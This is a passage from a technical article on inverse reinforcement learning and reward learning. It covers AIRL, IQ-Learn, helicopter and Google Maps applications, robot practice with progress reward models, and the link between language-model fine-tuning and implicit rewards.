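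In a harder test, a simulated four-legged ant learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs, and trained a new policy on the reward AIRL had recovered from the healthy ant. Under this policy, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs. The policy scored 130, while the one GAIL had learned on the healthy ant scored −59 and didn't move the disabled ant forwards. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, so the recovered reward was useful but far from a full substitute.

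They also moved a wall in a small maze to block the expert's route. No method except the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) repeated both tests. In the maze, where higher is better, AIRL scored −8.9 and GAIL scored −24.4. On the disabled ant, AIRL scored 112 and GAIL scored 1.

Restricting the reward to states can make imitation worse in the original environment. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a reward that could also depend on actions. With the unrestricted reward, AIRL performed about as well as GAIL on ordinary imitation.

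The reward learned at the end of training can also work poorly for training a new policy. By then, the discriminator only has to distinguish the expert from a policy that is already good, so it may no longer penalise the mistakes of an untrained policy. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by including behaviour from the previous 20 rounds in the discriminator's training data.

Other groups have had less success with transfer. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a variant of AIRL that reuses old data completed the changed maze, with very uneven results, but failed to relearn walking after a change to the ant's legs. Zhang and colleagues attribute poor transfer to soft actor-critic, the reinforcement learning algorithm that many such variants use, because it adds an entropy bonus to the policy's objective. If the expert had no such bonus, the learned reward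 has to compensate, and that correction depends on the original dynamics. They recommend recovering the reward with an algorithm that has no entropy bonus in its objective, and using soft actor-critic only to train the new policy.

### One function for both

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the contest between policy and discriminator. They train a single function Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The policy and the state values V follow from Q as in the maximum causal entropy model, with a noise scale of 1. Rearranging that model's equation for Q then gives the reward:

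r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Earlier methods start with a reward and have to plan to find Q, whereas going from Q to the reward takes only subtraction.

Suppose Q is 2 for braking and 1 for coasting, so the policy brakes 73% of the time. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, and that braking leads to a state with value 1.5 and coasting to one with value 0.5. The rewards are then 2 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.65 for braking and 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 for coasting. They differ by only 0.1, so most of the preference for braking comes from the higher value of the state it leads to.

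To fit Q, the program maximises

(average of φ(r(s, a)) over the expert's pairs) − (1 − γ) × (average V at the start).

The function φ penalises very large rewards. One version is φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), where α sets the strength of the penalty. The objective's first term raises the implied reward for what the expert did. Its second term lowers the best total of return and entropy that any policy could reach, so the expert has to do well compared with the alternatives. Garg and colleagues prove that this objective has a single peak when Q can be any function. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning a language model on example answers has the same objective if φ imposes no penalty and γ is 1.

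With one demonstration per task, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on Humanoid, close to the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233. On Ant, IQ-Learn scored 4,363, GAIL 2,299 and the expert 4,700. On Hopper, the rewards IQ-Learn recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards, but this was measured in the environment where the expert had acted. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the dynamics, so they can't simply be reused in an environment with different dynamics.

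### What each method needs

| Method | Practice in the environment | Training | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | One supervised objective | None separate from the policy |
| GAIL | Extensive | Alternates between policy and discriminator | None guaranteed |
| AIRL | Extensive | Alternates between policy and discriminator | Reusable under strict conditions |
| IQ-Learn | Optional | One objective for Q, plus a separate policy for continuous actions | Tied to the original dynamics |

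A learner learns to recover from unfamiliar states through practice. In DAgger, the expert supplies the right action for these states. GAIL and AIRL have to find it by trial and error, so they don't need the expert to stay available, but they need somewhere safe to make mistakes. For driving on a mountain road with a sheer drop, that means a simulator. A language model can practise easily by writing answers, and researchers have tried adversarial training on language models too.

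IQ-Learn can also learn by interacting with the environment, and Garg and colleagues then draw half of each training batch from the learner's own behaviour. The offline version, which uses only the demonstrations, reached expert performance from a single demonstration on Acrobot, a simple task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. But this version has no data on what happens after a serious mistake, and Simchowitz and colleagues' result on continuous actions applies to it as much as to behaviour cloning.

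Alternating training is hard to keep stable because each change to the policy changes the discriminator's task, and vice versa. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of methods in the same set-up, and mainly recommended considering methods without adversarial training. *RAPID* (2025), which applies IQ-Learn's successor *LS-IQ* (2023) to drone flight, reports that penalising rewards only on the expert's data, as IQ-Learn does, causes instability when actions are continuous. LS-IQ applies the penalty to a mixture of expert and learner data, which limits the size of both the rewards and Q.

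Most of these comparisons used trained programs as experts, and the results may not apply to human experts. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to test over 50 design choices, using demonstrations from both programs and humans. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, and that algorithms developed only on artificial demonstrations may perform badly on human ones.

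## What have these methods achieved in robots and vehicles?

Inverse reinforcement learning's early practical successes were on tasks such as flying a stunt or driving across a city, where engineers could list the relevant factors but couldn't say how much each one mattered. In most of today's robots, the reward instead comes from people who label the outcome of each attempt or from a model that estimates how far the task has advanced.

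### Helicopter aerobatics

Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng trained a radio-controlled helicopter to fly aerobatics (*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, 2010). A controller needs a target path to follow, and a good path for a flip is hard to write down. No real helicopter can fly the obvious one, which is to turn over in place. The team's expert pilot could fly the stunts, but each attempt came out differently.

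Their algorithm assumed that the pilot intended to fly the same path in every demonstration, but flew it with errors and at an uneven speed. It alternated between aligning the demonstrations in time and estimating the intended path. Because the pilot's errors differed between attempts, they largely cancelled out, and the inferred path could be better than any single demonstration. A habitual error would have remained in the inferred path, because the algorithm could not distinguish it from what the pilot intended.

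The reward penalised departures from the inferred path, with separate weights on position, heading, speed and control effort. These weights are tedious to tune by hand, so the team used inverse reinforcement learning to help set them. The helicopter flew flips, rolls, loops and several harder stunts at least as well as the pilot. Inferring the weights improved on hand-tuning, although the engineers still chose the form of the reward.

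### Routes for taxis and Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues first applied maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to taxis. They used location records from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and a road network of over 300,000 segments. The reward was a weighted sum of features such as road type, speed limit, number of lanes and the kind of turn at each junction.

Given a trip's start and destination, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance, on average, with the route the driver took. The route with the shortest expected time shared 72%. An older model that applied Boltzmann rationality to single turns instead of whole paths reached 77%, so most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' preferences, and less came from the maximum-entropy method. The inferred weights applied to any two places on the map, even if no taxi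 had driven between them. Ziebart and colleagues also used the weights to predict a driver's destination from the first part of the trip.

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Matt Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to the world's road network. The main obstacle was that every update requires solving a planning problem, and the network has hundreds of millions of segments. Their method uses a slower probabilistic planner for the first few steps from each point on a demonstrated route and a faster shortest-path planner for the rest. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters, enough to adjust the reward of individual road segments.

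Google measured how often the suggested route exactly matched the one people took. The match rate was about 16% higher for cars and 24% higher for two-wheelers with a learned reward than with one built from travel time and hand-set penalties. These are relative gains, so a match rate of 50% would become 58% for cars.

In one of Google's published examples, from Nottingham in England, the map marked a road as private because it had a large gate, so the old system sent drivers on a detour. Drivers used the road anyway because the gate was almost never closed, and the learner gave that segment a large positive reward. The reward compensated for the mistake in the map. This improves the suggested routes, but makes it harder to infer from the reward what drivers want.

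### Cloning first, then practice

General-purpose robots mostly start from behaviour cloning. An operator controls the robot remotely, and a vision-language-action model learns to predict the operator's actions from camera images and a written instruction. The robotics company Physical Intelligence writes in *π\*0.6* (2025) that with demonstrations alone, it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half of the time, but it is very hard to get it to succeed every time and at a person's pace. The company attributes this difficulty to compounding error.

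Its remedy is a procedure called Recap. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π\*0.6*, describe how it works:

1. The model trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, and then on demonstrations of the target task.
2. The robot attempts the task. In some attempts an operator watches and takes over to correct mistakes, much as in DAgger.
3. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
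4. A second network, the value function, learns from all of these data to predict the return from each moment onwards.
5. The policy trains again on all the data, good and bad, with an extra input that marks each action as better or worse than a threshold.

The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. For an attempt that is going well, the predicted return is therefore minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a stretch of actions is the reward collected plus the change in predicted return. Suppose the value function predicts 400 steps to go. If 50 steps later it predicts 330, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, because the robot has done 70 steps' worth of work in 50. If it predicts 380, the advantage is −30. The program marks an action "positive" when its advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task. It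 marks all the operator's corrections positive regardless of their advantage.

The last stage is still supervised learning. Suppose that in past attempts the robot grasped a handle from the left 70% of the time and from the right 30%, and that 20% of the left grasps and 80% of the right grasps earned a positive mark. Right grasps then make up 0.24 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 63%, of the positively marked actions. A policy trained to imitate both positively and negatively marked actions, with the mark as an input, will therefore grasp from the right 63% of the time instead of 30% if the input is always "positive" when it is deployed. Bad attempts are also useful, because the policy learns from them what to do less often.

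Amin and colleagues tested the method on making espresso, assembling cardboard boxes and folding laundry, each of which takes 5 to 15 minutes. On espresso and the most varied laundry, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the most varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without interruption.

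Two rounds of 300 unaided attempts raised throughput for T-shirt folding by 50%. Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones per round. It got slower at first, then doubled its throughput in the second round. The team also tried to remove one fault. They laid shirts out in a way that often led the cloned policy to misfold them, and required the collar to end up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

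On T-shirts and shorts, a version trained only on demonstrations and corrections did worse than the full method. A plausible reason, according to Physical Intelligence, is that an operator can spot a gross mistake but may not know when to step in to make a decent movement faster.

Labellers and engineers specified this reward; it was not inferred from what the operators valued. For laundry, the labellers judged the quality and placement of the fold, and for boxes they looked for damage and unstable stacking. Engineers gave every step the same penalty. If an operator folds slowly because a fabric is delicate, the value function counts the slowness as a loss as long as faster folds also pass inspection. The method can outperform its demonstrators because other people have defined what counts as better. It also needs people to label outcomes, make corrections and reset the scene between attempts.

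The company has since applied reinforcement learning to much shorter stretches of work. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the large model stays fixed while a small network learns to adjust its movements during the hardest moments, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw. The small network receives a compressed summary of the large model's internal state and updates hundreds of times a second. Learning to plug in an Ethernet cable took two hours of training, including only 15 minutes of robot data. The median attempt then took 66 time steps, compared with 228 for the original model and 146 for a human operator. Half of the robot's attempts were faster than any demonstration in the dataset, which would have been impossible for a method that only matched the operators. The goal of a task like this doesn't need to be inferred from demonstrations,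 because success just means that the plug is in its socket.

### Progress as a reward

A label of success or failure is a single score for up to 15 minutes of work. Many groups therefore train progress reward models, which use camera images and an instruction to estimate how far the task has advanced, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that the most common way to get training data without human labels is to take successful demonstrations and treat later frames as closer to completion. In a 200-frame demonstration, frame 50 gets a score of 0.25 and frame 150 gets 0.75.

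A progress model learns its reward from demonstrations, but in a different sense from inverse reinforcement learning. As Wang, Niu and colleagues explain in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026), it scores the state of the task directly, so it needs no planning and no account of why the demonstrator chose one action over another. It assumes only that the demonstrator kept getting closer to the goal. The learned score resembles a value function more than a reward, because it measures how near the task is to completion rather than what each step is worth.

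How engineers convert the score into a reward also matters. If the reward is the change in the score, the changes add up over an episode to the last score minus the first, as in potential shaping, and the robot gains nothing by waiting. If the reward is the score itself, a robot that waits for ten steps at 0.9 collects 9, while one that finishes at once collects 1. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in its real-robot experiments by subtracting 1 from the score at every step, so each step spent waiting at 0.9 gives a reward of −0.1.

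### When later frames are no closer

Real work doesn't progress at a steady rate. Labels based on time would show progress during the pauses at the start of Cowling's demonstrations, for example, even though the arm isn't moving. Operator errors make such labels even more misleading. If an operator drops a bottle halfway through and spends ten seconds retrieving it, the time-based score keeps rising while the bottle is on the floor.

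Filtering out failed demonstrations doesn't remove such moments. Wang and colleagues collected 3,156 episodes, about 15.7 hours, of a robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles, and every episode ended in success. Annotators still found mistakes in 18 of the 1,953 parcel demonstrations and 66 of the 959 bottle demonstrations. In the other 244 episodes, a policy ran the robot and a person stepped in to correct it, and 179 of these contained a mistake. DAgger and Recap rely on corrected episodes like these, so time is the poorest guide to progress in the recordings that help a policy most.

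Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames where something went wrong. The target score rises through each stage, falls during an error and rises again afterwards. The model also keeps a memory of earlier images, because the same picture can belong to different stages. When a scene could be either 20% or 80% complete, the program picks whichever value is nearer to its previous estimate, because an average of 50% would match neither.

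On the bottle task, this selection rule cut the average error from 6.0 to 3.3 points on a 100-point scale. An earlier model called SARM, trained on the same labels, had an error of 3.5 and was slightly better at putting frames in the right order. Most of the advantage over SARM on this task was smoothness. The comparison doesn't show how much the error labels helped, because both models had them.

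Standard tests can hide the problem. A popular measure checks whether a model's scores rise in the order of the video's frames, so a model that correctly lowers its score after a setback gets a lower rating.

### Models that have never seen failure

In GAIL and AIRL, the learner keeps supplying the discriminator with examples of bad behaviour, but progress models that learn from successful demonstrations have no such supply. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that robotics groups should deliberately collect and publish recordings of failed, clumsy and even dangerous behaviour, which they usually discard.

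Tian and colleagues tested three reward models on real robot videos that people had scored. One was trained on demonstrations and artificially altered copies of them, another used GPT-5 to judge the video, and the third was a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress. The researchers checked whether each model ranked pairs of attempts at the same task in the same order as people did. For picking up and placing objects, the rankings matched on 72% to 77% of pairs. For tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, the match fell to between 52% and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

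Most of the errors rewarded bad behaviour. In one video, a robot was told to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. It lifted the lid and knocked the bowl, but all three models kept giving it high scores. In the training data, movement towards the goal had always gone with success, so training had not taught the models to penalise collisions. Showing the GPT-5-based model videos of real failures before it evaluated a new attempt brought its rankings closer to people's.

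Fang and colleagues instead created failures in a simulator by switching off collision avoidance, shifting the grasp so that the gripper closed on air, or twisting the arm until it dropped the object. Together, the training and test sets contained about 27,000 episodes, including successes and some real recordings. The resulting model's average error was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.131 for a version trained without failures. On real recordings alone, its error rose to 0.259, which was still lower than that of every other model they tested.

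They also used the model's scores to improve a policy on a real robot arm. When the scores were added to the same training method, success rose from 60% to 80% on stacking cups and from 40% to 70% on putting a ball in a basket. Each figure comes from ten trials, so the gains are only two and three successes and could easily be chance.

### Do progress rewards produce better policies?

The results depend heavily on the starting policy. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used the order of frames from 24 datasets to train a vision-language model, then used the model's scores to improve a cloned policy. In simulation, the policy's success rate rose from 55.6% to 58.9%, compared with 60.7% when the reward was computed from the simulator's records. They trained one policy per condition, and repeated evaluations of the same policy varied by two or three points, so the 3.3-point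 gain is barely larger than the variation between evaluations.

On real robots, the researchers let the cloned policy attempt each task 60 times and scored the recordings. They then duplicated the best attempts, cut others off shortly after their best moment, discarded the worst, and repeated the cloning on this edited set. The table shows successes out of 60 after the second round of cloning. The untuned model is the vision-language model before it was trained on frame order.

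| Task | Cloned policy | With untuned model's scores | With trained model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put toy giraffe in bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Stack can on cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Pull tissue from box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

The trained model's scores helped on every task. Its special training doesn't explain the large gain on the tissue task, since the untuned model did at least as well there. The training mattered on the drawer task, where the untuned model's scores picked out the wrong attempts and made the robot perform much worse than before.

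Such scores help far less when a policy is trained from scratch. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStep*, trained policies this way on 75 simulated tasks with five progress models, including the one from Wu and colleagues. Average success ranged from 4.4% to 11.8% across the models, compared with 8.8% for a plain reward for finishing the task. This is probably because a cloned policy already moves through scenes like those in the demonstrations, where the order of frames is a fair guide to progress, while an untrained policy ends up in scenes that no demonstration contains.

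RoboStep uses the vision-language model more narrowly, only to judge whether the current step is complete. Another model first divides the task into steps and writes a reward for each. Average success rose to 49.0%. But the rewards within each step used exact positions from the simulator, which the five progress models didn't have, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work this way and how much from the better information.

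In this narrower job, wrongly accepting unfinished steps does more harm than wrongly rejecting finished ones. When the researchers made the checker accept 30% of unfinished steps, success on a set of test tasks fell from 94.0% to 21.8%. When it rejected 30% of finished steps, success fell only to 66.0%, because the robot could try again. Tian and colleagues found the first kind of error, excessive optimism, in existing reward models.

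Even a clear improvement in the policy would not show that the scores are accurate. The survey of progress models points out that success also depends on exploration, how the scene is reset and the policy's design. A score that only ranks a few attempts correctly can help a robot even if it is wrong about how much progress each attempt made.

### A reward that engineers can read

Most of these reward models are neural networks, so an engineer can't tell from inspecting one that it ignores collisions. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) infers a reward from demonstrations and writes it as a short Python program. A language model uses examples of expert and random behaviour to draft several programs that should score the expert's states higher. The method keeps the programs that best separate expert from random behaviour, using AIRL's measure of fit. It then gives the language model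 the states that a program got wrong, asks for a revision, and repeats the cycle. If necessary, it trains a policy on the best program and adds the policy's behaviour to the examples that should score low.

On BabyAI, a set of simple simulated worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball", GRACE used eight expert demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000. Policies trained on GRACE's reward succeeded every time at opening two doors in order, compared with 37% for GAIL. When a single reward had to cover many tasks, the success rates were 92% for GRACE and 31% for GAIL. On a new task that involved opening a matching door, GRACE's reward led to only 35% success, compared with 79% for training on the true reward. In these worlds, both methods treated only the last state of each expert demonstration as a good example, so they mainly had to recognise a finished task and didn't have to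 work out what an expert trades off along the way.

Sapora and colleagues attribute the small number of demonstrations needed to the language model's prior knowledge. Many programs would fit eight demonstrations perfectly, and the language model generates the ones a programmer would find sensible. The program could therefore look reasonable but reflect what people usually want in such a task rather than what this demonstrator wanted, although an engineer can read the code and object to it.

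GRACE works best when the program can refer to named objects and positions. On a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers, policies trained with GRACE's rewards scored about 5,800 to 5,900, compared with 6,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues expect neural networks to remain better at handling raw camera images, which most real robots rely on. They tested GRACE in simulated worlds and on the clock app of an Android phone, but haven't yet tried it on a physical robot.

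## Is fine-tuning on examples already a form of reward learning?

Supervised fine-tuning makes example answers more probable and uses no reward. Yet every fine-tuned model is the best policy for some reward function, and a developer can compute that reward by comparing the fine-tuned model's probabilities with the original model's. Several groups have used such rewards to train models further. It is less obvious why this should work, since the reward comes from the same examples.

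### From a reward to a policy and back

Let x be a prompt and y a whole answer. Training against a reward usually maximises the expected reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ is the starting policy. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the solution:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π₀ × exp(r / β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, rearrange it to get r = β log(π\* / π₀) + β log Z, and put this into the objective. The result is

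β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL term is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

The rearranged formula also works in the other direction, so any fine-tuned policy π is optimal for the implicit reward β log(π / π₀). Suppose a student asks a model how to tell a professor that an assignment will be late, and only three kinds of answer are possible. With β = 1, the numbers might be as follows.

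| Answer | Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite apology with a new date | 20% | 80% | 1.39 |
| Curt excuse | 50% | 15% | −1.20 |
| Something off the subject | 30% | 5% | −1.79 |

The exponential of 1.39 is 4, and four times 20% is 80%. As with the commuter's routes, adding the same number to all three rewards would leave the probabilities unchanged. That number can differ from prompt to prompt, so the implicit reward can be used to rank answers to the same prompt but not to compare answers to different prompts.

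A developer could also fit a reward to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward whose best policy π\* makes the demonstrations most probable. This is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with π₀ in place of a uniform distribution over answers. Zeng and colleagues point out that this method has the same objective as fine-tuning, but requires the policy to be optimal for some reward. If the reward can be any function, this constraint rules out nothing, because every policy that gives only answers π₀ could give has an implicit reward. Fitting the reward and fitting the policy then lead to the same model.

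Fitting the policy is much easier, however, because fitting a separate reward requires Z(x), a sum over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. A language model avoids this sum because its next-token probabilities already add up to 1.

The implicit reward is a poor guide to what the demonstrator values. It measures what fine-tuning changed, so it depends on the starting model. If the starting model had already given the three answers 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, all three would have an implicit reward of zero, even though the demonstrator's preferences would be the same. And if the fine-tuned model imitates the demonstrator badly, the formula still produces a reward, and the model's mistakes are optimal under that reward.

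### A reward for every token

The equivalence that Li and colleagues proved between fine-tuning and IQ-Learn is a version of this result for single tokens. With no discounting and no penalty on rewards, IQ-Learn chooses Q, and the state values V that follow from it, to maximise the average over the demonstrations of

Σ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)) − V(s₀).

In this model, log π(aₜ | sₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ), so we can replace each Q with log π + V(sₜ). Each state's value then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the values cancel, except for the value at the end of the text, which is zero. This leaves the sum of log π(aₜ | sₜ), which is the fine-tuning objective.

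The reward for each token is its log-probability plus a potential-shaping term in V. The demonstrations can't determine this term because V cancels. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is small when the error in the policy is small. But that theorem assumes a strongly convex penalty on rewards, and the equivalence with fine-tuning holds only without one.

Li and colleagues drop V to obtain a usable reward, which reward shaping allows without changing the optimal policy. The remaining log-probabilities are never positive, so a model that maximised their sum would learn to stop early. They therefore subtract the log-probability that a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning gives to the same token. A token's reward is high if the second half of fine-tuning made it more probable. When they changed a factor of 1.2 to 2.2 in one arithmetic answer, the reward dropped at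 the wrong digit and stayed roughly the same for most other tokens.

They then trained the fine-tuned models further with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of each token according to the reward that follows it. Both stages used the same 100,000 prompts from the Open-Orca dataset. The first three columns of results show how often GPT-4o preferred the new model's answer to the fine-tuned model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10.

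| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 5.74, 6.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 6.83, 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 5.23, 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% | 5.32, 5.54 |

The gains depended on the halfway checkpoint, and win rates fell to between 40% and 51% without it. The gains may also partly reflect stylistic preferences, because language models wrote some of the demonstrations and another judged the answers.

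### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives a single reward at the end of each answer: the log-ratio of the answer's probability under the fine-tuned model to its probability under the original pretrained model. It then trains the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. This stage can use prompts for which nobody has written an answer.

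They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a mixture of 326,000 instruction examples and then ran PPO on prompts from a different dataset. The average score over four benchmarks rose from 30.0 to 32.4. Fine-tuning for three times as long instead of running PPO lowered the score to 24.2, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. Accuracy at following instructions rose from 42.5% to 47.6%, while accuracy on school mathematics barely changed, from 46.5% to 46.9%.

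The central identity implies that if the penalty held the policy to the pretrained model with β = 1, the best policy would be the fine-tuned model, and this second stage would achieve nothing. Halving β squares the ratio between the two models' probabilities. In the example of the late assignment, the polite apology would go from 80% to 98%, the curt excuse from 15% to 1.4%, and the off-topic answer from 5% to 0.3%. The second stage then moves the model further in the direction fine-tuning took it. This helps if fine-tuning moved the model the right way but not far enough, but it also exaggerates any accidental habit in the examples, and the model no longer reproduces the expert's mix of answers.

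Length may be one such habit. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges conversational answers, Mistral's win rate rose from 4.6% to 13.2%, but only from 9.0% to 12.5% after correcting for length. In a second set-up, the researchers added 9,000 answers written by GPT-4 to the fine-tuning data. PPO then raised the uncorrected win rate by 5 points for Mistral and 9 points for LLaMA3-8B, but the corrected rate fell slightly for both. Longer answers could therefore account for the whole conversational gain in that set-up.

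They can't as easily explain the gains on tasks with definite right answers. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 31.5% to 45.4% on instructions and from 47.3% to 53.2% on mathematics. Part of Mistral's gain made up for an earlier loss. The extra 9,000 examples contained little mathematics and had cut its mathematics accuracy from 46.5% to 35.2%, and PPO brought it back up to 41.4%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving each token its own log-ratio as a reward, and the model's answers kept getting longer. Nearly every token earned a reward of zero or more, so longer answers seemed to earn more. Li and colleagues, however, found that token rewards beat a single reward at the end of the answer on every benchmark. In both cases, the token rewards add up to the reward for the whole answer, so without discounting, token rewards and a single final reward have the same best policy. The differences must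 come from how the training algorithms assign credit to individual tokens, so it is risky to draw strong conclusions from either result.

The method also depends on the quality of both models. Zhang and colleagues report that the reward carries over poorly to new prompts when the pretrained model is small, or when the fine-tuned model was trained on weak examples or overfitted its training data.

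### An earlier version with a penalty

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) had already connected fine-tuning with IQ-Learn in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They kept IQ-Learn's penalty on large rewards, so their method differs from ordinary fine-tuning. For each token, it minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ (V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′))².

The expression in brackets is the implied reward. With λ = 0, only the fine-tuning loss remains. A larger λ pushes training towards explanations of the demonstrations in which rewards are small, which ties the value of each state to the value of the next. The penalty adds an assumption about the reward but no new demonstrations.

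The group tested the method on summarisation, school mathematics and English-to-German translation, using T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model. Task scores improved slightly, and the answers became more varied. The gains were larger with fewer examples or longer answers, as one would expect if errors compound. For the largest T5 model, each update took about 1.4 seconds instead of 1.0.

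Generating new answers during training would have added another 1.8 seconds per update, and on the smallest T5 model it increased variety but hardly improved accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that it helps little because a language model can't remove a wrong word once it has written it, whereas a robot that drifts off course can correct its path.

They also checked whether the rewards tracked quality, using versions that had trained on some of their own answers. The correlation with a standard score was about 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics. For models trained with λ = 0, it was between −0.05 and 0.04. This may be because likelihood alone leaves V undetermined, so a reward computed from it is very noisy. However, the scores for summaries and translations measure overlap with reference texts, so a high correlation mostly means that the reward is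 higher for answers resembling the demonstrations.

### Why would a second stage help?

A reward model contains no information about people's judgements beyond its training data, and answers that a model generates for itself add none. On this reasoning, learning a reward and then training a policy against it could do no better than fitting the policy directly.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They worked mainly with comparisons, in which people say which of two answers is better, but they argue that the same analysis applies to demonstrations. They proved that the direct and two-stage routes give the same policy if the reward model can express exactly the rewards that policies imply and both fits are perfect.

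Their experiments came close to those conditions, but the two-stage route still did better. The researchers trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. One policy learned directly from people's comparisons, through direct preference optimisation. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint. They used it to rank 25 new summaries for each post and trained the policy on the best and worst. Both policies were trained with the same optimiser and settings. The second policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and this gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of data.

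Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good reward can be much simpler than a good policy. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs the right turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. The first stage therefore finds a simple reward, and the second has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas direct fitting searches among all policies. Ng and Russell had earlier argued that the reward is the shorter description, but here the reward model and the policy can be networks of the same size.

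A reward is easier to learn than a policy, even though each determines the other. Getting the policy from the reward requires solving a planning problem, and the policy's scores for each token already include the solution. A learner that fits those scores directly therefore has to learn the consequences of every token as well as the goal. Consistent with this, separate reward models predicted held-out comparisons better than rewards computed from a policy's log-probabilities.

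The explanation also predicts when the advantage should disappear, and Swamy and colleagues tried two such cases:

- With summaries of only two words, there is almost nothing to plan, so the policy is about as simple as the reward. The advantage of the two-stage route shrank to about one point.
- They replaced people's judgements with a score for how many words of a reference summary appear in the same order. To compute that score, a reward model would have to know the reference summaries, and a policy with that knowledge could simply copy them. The two-stage route brought no gain, although a second pass of direct training still improved the score slightly.

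They also found evidence against several rival explanations. For example, if extra samples just made optimisation easier, more of them should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result. Their explanation is plausible but not established, because all this evidence comes from summarisation and because shortening the answers to two words also leaves less room for any kind of improvement.

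Learning a reward simpler than the policy doesn't explain the gains from implicit rewards, because Li and colleagues' and Zhang and colleagues' rewards are both ratios of two policies. Swamy and colleagues found that a policy's implicit reward can pick out the better answers from the policy's own samples, but a separate reward model ranked them much more accurately. The gains probably come from amplification and, in Zhang and colleagues' case, from the additional prompts.

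### Other ways the equivalence fails

The identity treats a whole answer as one choice by a model that can represent any policy. Real training can depart from this in at least three ways:

- The model may be too limited to match the demonstrator. Suppose half of an expert's condolence letters are formal and half are chatty. Fine-tuning penalises a model heavily for giving either style a low probability, so a weak model may cover both by also writing awkward mixtures. Training against a reward penalises the awkward letters and can settle on one style.
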